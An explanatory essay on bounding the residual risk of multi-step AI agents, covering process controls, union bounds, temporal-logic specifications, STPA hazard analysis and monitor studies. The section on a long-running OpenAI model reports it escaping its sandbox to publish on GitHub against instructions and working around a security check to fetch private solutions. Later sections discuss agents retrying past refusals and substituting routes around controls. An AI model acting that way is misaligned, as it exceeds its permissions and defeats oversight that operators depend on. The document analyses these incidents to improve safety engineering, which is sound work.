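# Process controls, residual risk and formal guarantees for AI systems that act over many steps

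## What it means to bound the risk that remains

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing a series of actions, usually calls to software tools, and observing the result of each. Unlike a chatbot that answers a prompt and stops, an agent settling an invoice may open a mailbox, look up a supplier, edit a spreadsheet and send a message, choosing each action based on the results so far. Developers add controls to make harmful behaviour by agents rarer. It is harder to determine how much risk remains with those controls in place, and whether anyone can give a number that this risk does not exceed.

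The word "agent" is older than current AI systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) starts from the textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which would include a thermostat. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, narrows the term to general-purpose systems that plan and act on their own to achieve complex goals. Such an agent usually consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that runs the tools and keeps the model going from one turn to the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop as repeatedly gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

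A *run*, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and their results on one task. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) write it as the user's request, followed by each action and the observation it returned, then the final response. They measure the whole run because a final answer can look good even when it rests on a wrong document or a faulty tool result.

A *harmful run* is one whose outcome meets the stated definition of harm, even if each action in it looked acceptable. An agent might copy a confidential file into a project folder and, forty steps later, e-mail everything in that folder to a supplier, with permission for both actions. Osogami's argument for limiting autonomous operation depends on cases like this. Designers can forbid actions that are dangerous in themselves, but the number of dangerous sequences grows with sequence length.

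### Process controls and residual risk

A *process control* is a measure that applies while the agent works. Permission checks compare each proposed action with a rule and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person; *AgentWall* (2026) places such a layer between the agent and the host computer. Isolation confines the agent to a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, so that a bad action can affect less. Human approval requires a person to agree to an action before it runs. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), each approval expires and covers only one exact call, so the agent cannot reuse it for another. Monitors scan the agent's actions, outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. Budgets cap the number of tool calls or the money spent, and circuit breakers hand the work to a human after repeated failures. Stop switches outside the agent's control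 let an operator halt it.

Process controls cover some steps and not others, often on purpose. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents for scientific computing that can edit files in the user's own project directories without a prompt but always need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory. They need no approval to read. This sensibly spares the user hundreds of prompts, but it leaves the steps without prompts no safer than before. Controls can also miss steps by mistake. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that the agents now in use rely on imperfect rules of thumb, which may not call for a human when one is needed.

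The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of risk in the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. An *upper bound* on residual risk is a number that the true risk does not exceed, given stated assumptions and, if the number is based on data, a stated confidence. Every upper bound also needs a *horizon*, the number of steps or length of time it covers.

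### Four statements about the same agent

A hypothetical office agent reads files and sends e-mail for an organisation's staff. It takes 200 actions a run and makes 10,000 runs a month, or two million actions a month. The harm is a confidential file leaving the organisation. The agent's developer adds an approval prompt for outgoing attachments and tests the result. Four quite different sentences could then appear in the safety report.

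"The control cut harmful runs by 90%" describes a *risk reduction*, a comparison of two frequencies. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally as the probability of catastrophe within a fixed horizon without the control, divided by the same probability with it. A 90% cut corresponds to a ratio of 10. In one worked case, a simulated warehouse robot starts with a sensor fault and the horizon is 0.75 seconds. The ratio is 1.527, so the control helps, but the probability of catastrophe with the control is still 0.506. Karim and colleagues warn that their risk scores are for comparison and do not estimate absolute losses. The same caution applies to most percentages of this kind.

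"We estimate the rate at 0.2%" at least gives a specific rate. If two of 1,000 test runs ended in a leak, 0.2% is the natural estimate. But the estimate includes no margin for error, and a somewhat higher true rate could easily have produced the same two leaks.

The statement "with 95% confidence the rate is at most 0.6%" adds the margin, and the same two leaks in 1,000 independent runs support it. The 95% describes the method, which yields a limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. A *credible* bound instead comes from updating a prior belief about the rate on the data. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a bound does not limit how often the procedure errs at each fixed true rate. The paper also separates sampling error from the "transport assumption" that the probabilities measured in the test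 are at least as high as those the agent will have in use. In the paper's setting, the test does not check this assumption, and the stated confidence does not include the chance that it is false.

"It is proved that no confidential file can leave if assumptions A hold" is another kind of claim. Here A might be that every confidential file carries a correct label and that all mail passes through one program, which refuses labelled attachments. If someone forgets a label, the file can leave even though the proof is correct. In practice, a proof can leave out a wide range of cases. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) derives lower limits on the probability that a language model stays safe through a conversation with an attacker. Its formal result covers attackers who alter a reference message slightly,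 by up to five characters in the main experiments, but not attackers who steer a conversation by its meaning over several turns. Liu and colleagues tested attacks of the second kind on six models and measured safety rates above their certified limits, but the proof does not guarantee those rates.

Only the confidence limit and the conditional proof are upper bounds in the sense above. The percentage cut is the easiest to mistake for a bound, because a large cut sounds as if it leaves little risk. Calculating the risk over a long run shows how much can remain after a large cut.

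### From the risk of a step to the risk of a run

Let $p_t$ be the chance that harm occurs at step $t$, given everything that has happened so far, including that no harm has occurred yet. A run of $T$ steps is harmless only if it gets through all of them. It gets through the opening step with probability $1 - p_1$, then through the next with probability $1 - p_2$, and so on, and the product of these factors is the chance of a clean run. Therefore

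$$P(\text{harmful run}) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t).$$

The formula does not require the steps to be independent, since each $p_t$ already takes account of the earlier ones. Because the history differs from run to run, the equation is exact only if $p_t$ is the average over all runs that reach step $t$ unharmed. An agent's steps usually depend on one another. Opoku and Banahene give the example of a bad retrieval that causes a bad tool call, which causes a bad answer.

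A simpler expression is never too low:

$$P(\text{harmful run}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

This is the *union bound*. Harm can first occur at step $t$ only if the run has reached that step unharmed, so the step contributes $p_t$ times a factor of at most one to the total risk. The sum leaves out this factor and counts the full $p_t$ for every step. This bound, too, holds without assuming that the steps are independent.

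For the office agent, suppose that $p_t$ is 1 in 10,000 at every step. The union bound gives 200 × 0.0001, or 2% a run. The exact formula gives 1.98%. At 10,000 runs a month, the expected number of harmful runs is 198 a month, even though the risk at each step seems small.

The two expressions give similar values only while the total is small. Liu and colleagues calculate the product for a conversation with at least a 0.95 chance of staying safe at each turn. The guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 0.60 over 10 turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50. By 20 turns the union bound is uninformative, because 20 × 0.05 is 1 and no risk can exceed 100%.

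The union bound can also be used to set a risk budget, by dividing the total acceptable probability of failure among the steps. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, divides this total evenly over three kinds of risk and all the steps of the horizon. The paper describes the even split as easy to apply but not necessarily efficient. The office agent has one kind of harm, so its budget is divided only by steps. If the organisation will accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 per run, each step may carry a risk of 5 in a million. If it wants at most a 1% chance of any leak in a whole month, the budget covers two million steps, and each may carry a risk of 5 in a billion.

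### Why a 90% cut is not a bound

If the approval prompt removes 90% of the risk at every step, $p_t$ falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The run risk drops to just under 0.2%, and the expected number of harmful runs falls from 198 to about 20 a month. That is a substantial improvement, but if runs fail independently, the chance of a month without any leak is still only about 1 in 500 million.

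The figure of 20 depends on the original step risk of 1 in 10,000. If that risk had been 1 in 1,000, the same control with the same 90% success would have reduced the count from about 1,810 a month to 198, so a reader who knows only the percentage cannot tell these two organisations apart.

Knowing the starting level for most steps is not enough either. Suppose the prompt works as described on 199 of the 200 steps, but on the remaining step the agent sends routine mail to an internal address, where no prompt appears even though some internal addresses forward to people outside. If the risk at that step is 1 in 100, the expected count is about 120 harmful runs a month instead of 20. If no limit on that step's risk is known, its term in the union bound has to be 1, and the bound gives no useful limit on the risk of the run, however low the risk at the other 199 steps.

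To bound the run risk, a developer needs a cap $c_t$ for every step, with $p_t \le c_t$ whatever has happened earlier in the run. The run risk is then at most the sum of the caps. In principle, the sum of average step risks would also work if the averages came from the same runs the claim covers. But a developer has averages from tests or from last month's runs. If the agent opens a hostile e-mail in more of next month's runs, the averages change and the old sum is no longer guaranteed to bound the run risk. Caps that hold after every history remain valid when the mix of runs changes, and they also cover step risks that rise during a run.

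Averages are less reliable when harm requires several successes in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model a dangerous task as a chain of milestones. Their bound requires the cap on each attempt's probability of success to hold after every complete history, including the contents of the agent's memory. A cap on the average is too weak, as their example of a task with two milestones shows. Every attempt succeeds if a hidden factor is present, which happens with probability $r$, and fails otherwise. When each milestone is tested separately from a fresh start, its success rate is $r$, and multiplying the two rates gives $r^2$ for the pair. But the true probability of completing both in two attempts is $r$, because an agent that has passed one milestone is certain to pass the other.

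The office agent could easily be in this position. Suppose that in 1 run in 100 it opens a confidential file that it does not need for the task, and in 1 run in 100 it sends whatever file it has open to an outside address. Multiplying these rates gives 1 leak in 10,000 runs, or one a month. If a planted instruction in an incoming e-mail causes both actions, the rate is 1 in 100, or a hundred leaks a month, although the average rate of each action is unchanged.

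## Writing the claim: which harm, under what conditions, for how long, at what level

The office agent may leak one file a month or a hundred, depending on the mail it receives. A bound on its risk has no definite meaning until the developer writes down which mail the bound covers. The developer also has to decide which event counts as harm, how long a period of operation the claim covers, and how much risk is tolerable.

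### Four choices

The claim must name an event that an observer could recognise in the record of a run. "A confidential file leaves the organisation" does not specify whether a pasted paragraph counts, or a summary, or an attachment that nobody outside opens. Two developers could examine the same 10,000 runs and report different leak rates because one counts only attachments. A low leak rate also does not show that the agent is useful, since an agent that sends no mail leaks nothing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what agents do, therefore uses the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety condition.

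The conditions of use matter just as much. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a program is reliable only relative to a particular environment, and the same operating system can be far more dependable at one site than at another. For the office agent, the environment includes the tasks that staff set, the files it can open and the mail it receives. If nobody is trying to cause a leak, the developer can describe this environment with frequencies from past months. An attacker who keeps rewriting a malicious e-mail until it works makes those frequencies useless. The claim then has to list what the attacker can do and hold for everything on the list.

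The horizon can be a number of actions, a run or a calendar period, but it must be long enough for the harm to happen. Suppose the agent saves a confidential file to a folder that the organisation shares with a supplier, and the supplier opens the file the next morning. If the claim defines the harm as "an outsider reads the file" and the horizon ends at the agent's last action, it does not cover this leak. The developer can extend the horizon or count saving the file to a shared folder as the harm.

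As for the level, the organisation's budget of a 1% chance of any leak in a month allows each of the 10,000 runs a risk of 1 in a million. The whole claim is then:

*While staff use the agent for ordinary correspondence, and outsiders can send it any e-mail but cannot alter its software or the labels on files, the probability that a run of at most 200 actions makes confidential content available to anyone outside the organisation is at most 1 in a million.*

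### The claim as a condition on runs

A proof needs the harm in a form that is either true or false of a given run. Write a run as a finite sequence of states and actions,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \ldots, a_T, s_T), \qquad T \le 200,$$

where $s_0$ is the state of the files and mailboxes at the start and $s_t$ is their state after action $a_t$. *Temporal logic* is a notation for conditions on such sequences. It adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic, among them $\mathbf{G}$, which means "at every step". The office agent's safety condition is

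$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{outside} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{confidential}).$$

The fact *outside* is true at a step if the action makes some content available to an outsider, and *confidential* is true if that content comes from a confidential file. The arrow means "if ... then" and $\neg$ means "not". The formula means that at every step, if content goes outside, it is not confidential. Dantas and colleagues define safety properties in the same way, using a version of the logic for finite sequences because an agent's plan ends. The notation can also express order, for instance that the agent must authenticate a user before reading that user's data.

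The formula itself contains no probability. That comes in with the conditions of use. Let $E$ be the set of environments that the claim allows, one for each permitted mix of tasks and each strategy open to the attacker. The claim becomes

$$P_e(\tau \not\models \varphi) \le 10^{-6} \quad \text{for every } e \in E,$$

where $\tau \not\models \varphi$ means that the run breaks the condition. Removing the attacker from $E$ makes the claim much easier to meet, although the formula and the number stay the same.

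The meaning of $\varphi$ also depends on how the software determines whether *confidential* is true. If it checks only the folder's label, $\varphi$ holds even for the earlier run in which the agent copied a confidential file into a project folder and later e-mailed the contents. The state therefore has to record where content came from, through every copy. Whether a monitor can observe this when the agent sends the e-mail is a separate problem.

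### Finding the hazards

A formula covers only the harms that someone thought to write down, so safety engineers look for hazards before they specify anything. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions.

The classic method is the *fault tree*. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or". For the office agent, one branch might be "the agent attaches a confidential file *and* the approver clicks through without looking". Fault trees are useful mainly because an analyst who knows how often each failure at the bottom occurs, and how the failures depend on one another, can calculate how often the top event occurs.

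The method works less well when no component fails. When the office agent writes to an internal address that forwards to someone outside, the agent, the approval prompt and the mail server all work as designed. An analyst could add a branch for forwarding rules, but would have to think of them first, and asking what could break gives little help with that.

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find unsafe interactions among controllers. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. For each command, they ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be unsafe, and they trace how that could happen. In the forwarding case, the unsafe command is "send without a prompt", and it is unsafe because neither the agent nor the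 prompt receives any feedback about forwarding rules. The specification must therefore make *outside* true for internal addresses that forward to outsiders as well.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to study how people lose control of AI systems. They go through the parts of a control loop, such as the controller, its picture of the process, the sensors and the delays, and list ways AI could make each inadequate. They stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard. Their analysis covers a simple control loop in operation and leaves out multi-agent and self-modifying systems.

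Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to a coding agent that a generic AI company uses internally, and reconstruct the company's controls from public documents. They decided against fault trees, partly because these assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. In their control structure, a safety team, a software engineer and the agent all act directly or indirectly on the company's code. The agent is a controller because it changes the code, but the other two also control it.

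One of the unsafe actions Carlucci and colleagues find is a kill command that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The safety team may have recognised the danger but taken too long to decide, or the warning may have sat in a queue. They also question whether the 30-minute monitoring delay in the public record is short enough, since an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time. A specification therefore needs a time limit, because "the safety team can stop the agent" would not cover this hazard on its own.

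STPA does not supply the probabilities needed for a bound, and Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate any. They argue that loss of control has no established breakdown into measurable steps and no catastrophic precedents to count, and that tests of models' inclination to cause it are immature. They also concede that other analysts would probably have produced a different list of hazards. STPA is therefore better for deciding which events a claim should cover, and a fault tree is more useful afterwards, for events whose causes have known failure rates. The developer cannot be sure that the list is complete with either method.

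### Harms that do not fit the formula

Some harms, such as loss of control, have no definition that a program could apply to a run. Barrett and colleagues quote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If a stop switch fails for an hour and then works again, the event arguably meets the EU's definition but not the report's. Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control is a harm in itself or a hazard that may lead to one. Someone who takes the first view would count that hour as a harm even if the agent did nothing bad during it.

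A developer can replace "loss of control" with a condition that a program can check, such as "the agent halts within 60 seconds of a stop command". This condition is reasonable to specify, but it is narrower than loss of control. An agent that schedules a job to run overnight and then halts on time satisfies it. The bound then applies only to late halts, and the developer should not present it as a bound on loss of control.

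Other harms can be defined precisely enough but span several runs. The office agent might copy a confidential file into a project folder on Monday and, in a new run on Thursday, e-mail the folder to a supplier. If each run starts with a fresh record, both can satisfy $\varphi$, because Monday's run sends nothing outside and by Thursday the software may no longer have a record of the file's origin. The remedy is to carry the record of where content came from across runs, or to treat the whole month as a single sequence of two million actions.

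Harm that accumulates slowly is harder to specify, because it may be impossible to identify a single harmful run. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which the coding agent writes code and tests, the company merges them, and the agent later reads them as background for its next task. Any consistent bias in the agent's work gradually enters the tests that are supposed to detect it. They also expect permission exceptions to pile up while review requirements stay the same and the volume of code grows. They derived these patterns from public documents and did not observe them in a company. Their method for this part also assumes that no agent is deliberately working around the controls.

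### Errors in translation

Few of the people who know what an organisation needs can write temporal logic, so a language model could translate their requirements for them. If the translation is wrong and nobody notices, the organisation can approve an unsafe agent on the basis of a correct proof about the wrong formula.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured this kind of error for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects in a task, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end, so that a planning program can search for a sequence of actions. The benchmark pairs each of 145,918 plain-language task descriptions with a correct PDDL version. The tasks come from three toy worlds: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

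Because many different PDDL files can describe the same task, comparing their text would reject correct answers. Zuo and colleagues instead turn the model's file and the reference into graphs, add goal facts that are necessarily true but unstated, and check whether renaming the objects can make the graphs match. GPT-4o, without task-specific training, produced files that were grammatical in 96.1% of cases and solvable in 94.4%, but semantically correct in only 24.8%. For roughly 70% of its answers, a planner could find a valid plan for the wrong problem. The highest share of semantically correct files, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model that they had trained on the task. Many of the models' errors were fairly superficial. The models often declared types for the objects, as other versions of these toy worlds do, although the version in the prompt had no types.

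The range from 24.8% to 34.2% comes from 2024 models, though Dantas and colleagues still cite it as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested a sample of 60 problems. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 gave a semantically correct answer in 93.2% of the cases it completed and Claude Opus 4.7 in 96.7%. After at most two rounds of automatic repair, Opus 4.7 got all 60 right.

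Less is known about tasks that involve time and numerical quantities, as many safety requirements do. Rosa and colleagues tested models on 60 such tasks. Automatic checks accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's answers and 93.3% of Opus 4.7's, but only 6.7% and 25% respectively had the same structure as the reference. An answer with a different structure can still be correct, but these tasks had no test of meaning that could show whether it was. One of the automatic checks was a second language model acting as a critic. In an audit of 24 answers from the experiments with a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, the critic agreed with human judgement on 13 and accepted three of the seven that humans considered unfaithful.

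A language model may also write a formula for a requirement that the formal language cannot express. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed in PDDL for the world provided, and the correct response was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered 92% to 96% of the 90 correctly, but each produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed. In a safety specification, such a mistake would be worse than a refusal, because the requirement would appear to be covered.

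Studies of translation into temporal logic give a more detailed picture of what goes wrong:

- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results for most requirements but repeated failures on a few. One was a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. The models often left out one half of it.
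- *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a model that read "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs".
- In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o had to use the facts already defined for a given system and got the meaning right only 8.3% of the time, mainly because it used the wrong facts or invented new ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do better.
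- *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that success falls as formulas get larger and nest more conditions about time.

One of these errors is to leave out half of a rule. Suppose an office's rule is "the legal team may send contracts outside; everyone else may only read them", but the formula contains only the legal team's permission. A program that allows whatever the formula does not forbid will let anyone send a contract, and a proof that the program follows the formula will still succeed. The developer can detect some of these errors by writing out sample runs, having staff mark them as harmful or harmless, and checking that the formula sorts them the same way. Because this tests only examples, any proof should state as an assumption that the formula matches the intended rule.

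### Setting a tolerable level

Older safety-critical industries have had to set numerical limits on tolerable risk. Littlewood gives a requirement of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour for the flight-control systems of civil aircraft, where a failure can be catastrophic. For the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the requirement was $10^{-3}$ failures per demand. He writes that the acceptable level ultimately depends on what society regards as acceptable, which regulators usually judge after an analysis of costs and benefits. General-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard, according to Carlucci and colleagues, so the developer of an agent has no comparable figure to adopt.

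The aviation figure is a failure rate per hour of flight, while the nuclear figure is a probability of failure per *demand*, an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. The factor of a million between them therefore doesn't show that the nuclear figure is laxer. Flight-control software works continuously and can fail at any time in the air. At $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would expect one failure a century. A reactor protection system acts only when there is a demand. With a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per demand, it would be expected to fail once in a thousand years if there is one demand a year, or once in ten years if there are a hundred.

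The unit also determines what evidence the developer needs. A rate per hour requires operating time under realistic conditions, while a rate per demand requires a realistic sample of demands and a separate limit on how many will occur. In practice, testing can support a figure near $10^{-3}$ per demand, but not $10^{-9}$ per hour.

The office agent's limit of 1 in a million per run corresponds to the earlier budget of 5 in a billion per action. If a run takes twenty minutes, it also corresponds to 3 in a million per hour of operation, which is 3,000 times the flight-control figure. These figures are equivalent only while the number of actions per run and the length of a run stay the same. If a new model takes on longer tasks and uses 2,000 actions per run instead of 200, the per-action claim could remain true while the risk per run rose tenfold. To maintain the per-run claim, the developer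 would have to show that the average action had become ten times safer.

The approval prompt by itself resembles the reactor's protection system, because it matters only when the agent tries to send something confidential. If it misses 1 attempt in 1,000 and there are 100 attempts a month, the organisation can expect a leak about every ten months. But while the plant determines how often a reactor's protection system is needed, an attacker can choose how often the prompt is needed. If hostile e-mails provoke 10,000 attempts a month, the same prompt, still missing 1 in 1,000, would let through about ten files a month.

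## What controls on the process achieve over a whole run

Repeated attempts can come from an attacker or from an agent that keeps working towards a goal after a control blocks an action. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had done this during internal use.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, it behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

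One task was a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the competition's rules, which called for publishing on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, was supposed to prevent this. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

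In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem. The solutions were private, but it tried to retrieve them from the system that scored submissions. A security check stopped the first attempt, and the model then worked around the check. It described this openly in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded that checking one action at a time is not enough for a model that acts for hours or weeks, because acceptable steps can add up to a harmful run. It made four changes before restoring limited access:

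- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, because its models had been worse at this in long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the work should continue.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, recommends reconstructing how a run reached its end to distinguish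 reliable compliance from runs that happen to finish safely. The timed-out command was a failure by that standard, regardless of its severity.

The replay gives little evidence of how often the model would cause harm in future. OpenAI did not publish the number of environments or the share of bad actions caught, so no rate can be calculated. OpenAI also notes that the reconstruction was imperfect and that the model's behaviour varies at random, so the model did not necessarily attempt the same bad action again. A clean replay could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model did nothing they needed to stop. OpenAI had rebuilt the safeguards in response to incidents of this kind, so success on these incidents is weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet, which is the kind the original tests missed.

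OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It does not give the number of runs, and any circumvention the monitor missed might also have gone unnoticed.

### Acceptable steps that add up

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, measured how much a monitor misses when it looks at single steps. They gave 40 tasks to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model in a simulated environment and recorded 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps. Some of the tasks resemble the office agent's. In one, an agent asked to summarise customer feedback for the team searches the customer database, reads some e-mails, saves a working file and sends the summary with raw customer data still in it.

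At each step, Dhodapkar and Pishori assign the run one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far and whether its actions can be undone. They then count how often runs move from each level to each other level in one step. These frequencies form a matrix $P$, and the chance that a run now at level $i$ will reach a violation within $h$ steps is

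$$[P^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

This treats the run as a *Markov chain*, in which the next level depends only on the current one. A run that reaches "violated" stays there, because an action such as sending an e-mail can't be undone.

The results varied so much by type of task that an average over all the tasks would have been badly wrong for each type. In research and communication tasks, a run at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, and one at the elevated level had a 97% chance. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level.

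Dhodapkar and Pishori used these probabilities to build a monitor and compared it with simpler ones on 72 runs they had set aside, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule applied to each step | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
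| Markov monitor with a record of the run | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The Markov monitor had two advantages unrelated to its memory of the run. The same kind of rules that update its risk level also determined which runs counted as violations. Those rules check which tool the agent used but cannot detect whether it had removed the private data from an e-mail before sending it.

The monitor is also given the type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. If the 72 test runs have the same mix as the full set, as the sampling method implies, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task without looking at any actions would catch about 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 of the 34 safe runs. The monitor catches and wrongly flags the same percentages. The comparison is good evidence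 that judging steps alone works badly, but it does not measure how much a record of the run adds.

A monitor that reads complete runs has a different weakness: its verdict may come after the harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for the harder task of prediction. A language model is given only the early part of a run, in which every step looks acceptable, and must estimate how likely the run is to end in an unethical action.

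### Agents that keep trying

Persistence can raise the risk of a run without any change in how well a control handles a single attempt. Suppose a control stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get past it. If an agent gives up after one refusal, it gets through in 1 run in 1,000. If it tries once a minute for an hour, and each attempt has the same independent chance, it gets through with probability

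$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%.$$

An agent that learns from each refusal would do even better. A developer who had tested the control only on models that gave up would have measured the 99.9% rate correctly but underestimated the risk of a run by a factor of almost 60.

The risk per step can also rise during a long run because the agent forgets its instructions, as OpenAI's models tended to do. With its approval prompt working as described, the office agent had a step risk of 1 in 100,000 and had about 20 harmful runs a month. Suppose the developer measured that step risk on 50-step tasks, and it is ten times higher in the remaining 150 steps of a real run. The union bound is then 50 × 0.00001 + 150 × 0.0001, or 1.55%, and the expected count is about 154 harmful runs a month. The tenfold increase is invented for the example, since OpenAI published no step risks, but tests on 50-step tasks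 could not rule it out.

*Substitution* occurs when an agent that cannot take one route to an outcome takes another. A control can then reduce the risk at one step and increase it at a later one. Suppose the office agent would e-mail a confidential file to an outsider 100 times a month, and the approval prompt stops 90 of those e-mails. If in 30 of the 90 cases the agent puts the file in a folder shared with the outsider instead, 40 leaks remain, so the prompt has cut leaks by 60%, although the mail log records a 90% drop.

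Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that refusals might make later steps riskier in general, because a refusal puts the agent in a situation that was rare in its training. The agent is more likely to make a mistake there, and each mistake can lead it into a still less familiar situation. The number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the run's length instead of in proportion to it, according to a known result about systems that learn by imitation. None of the studies they reviewed tested this hypothesis.

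### Measured reductions in two studies

The review by Dantas and colleagues covers 38 studies, and two of them illustrate how much depends on what the experimenters count.

In the first, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, report a 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour by a household agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in a simulated home. For each task, Wang and colleagues recorded 30 runs and used them to estimate the chance that a run would stay safe from any given situation. When the estimate fell below 90%, the monitor prompted the agent to reconsider. The share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, which still leaves about one run in seven. Task completion fell from 59.38% to 47.74%. (Dantas and colleagues give the completion rate as 80.4%, but that is the share of the original rate that the agent kept.)

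A stricter version stopped the run at the same threshold. Only 2.60% of runs were then unsafe, less than a fifth of the rate with prompting, but the agent completed just 10.42% of its tasks. The two versions were close when measured per completed task. For every 100 tasks completed, there were about 68 unsafe runs with no monitor, 29 with prompting and 25 with stopping. An organisation that restarted stopped tasks until they were done might therefore gain little from the stricter version.

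In the second study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents worked on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent has to change airline bookings or retail orders while following written rules, such as verifying the customer's identity first, and another language model plays the customer.

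Sah and colleagues tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs each. In the simplest, the model acted alone. The second added a planning stage and a checker that could reject a proposed action and explain why. The third also gave the checker the written rules. The planner, the actor and the checker were all the same model with different instructions. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last proposal anyway. Each model attempted 165 tasks three times in each design, for a total of 2,970 runs.

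On retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's proposals that broke a rule. With the written rules in the checker, the model completed only 0.6% of those tasks both correctly and within the rules. The share of tasks completed this way was below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, design and type of task.

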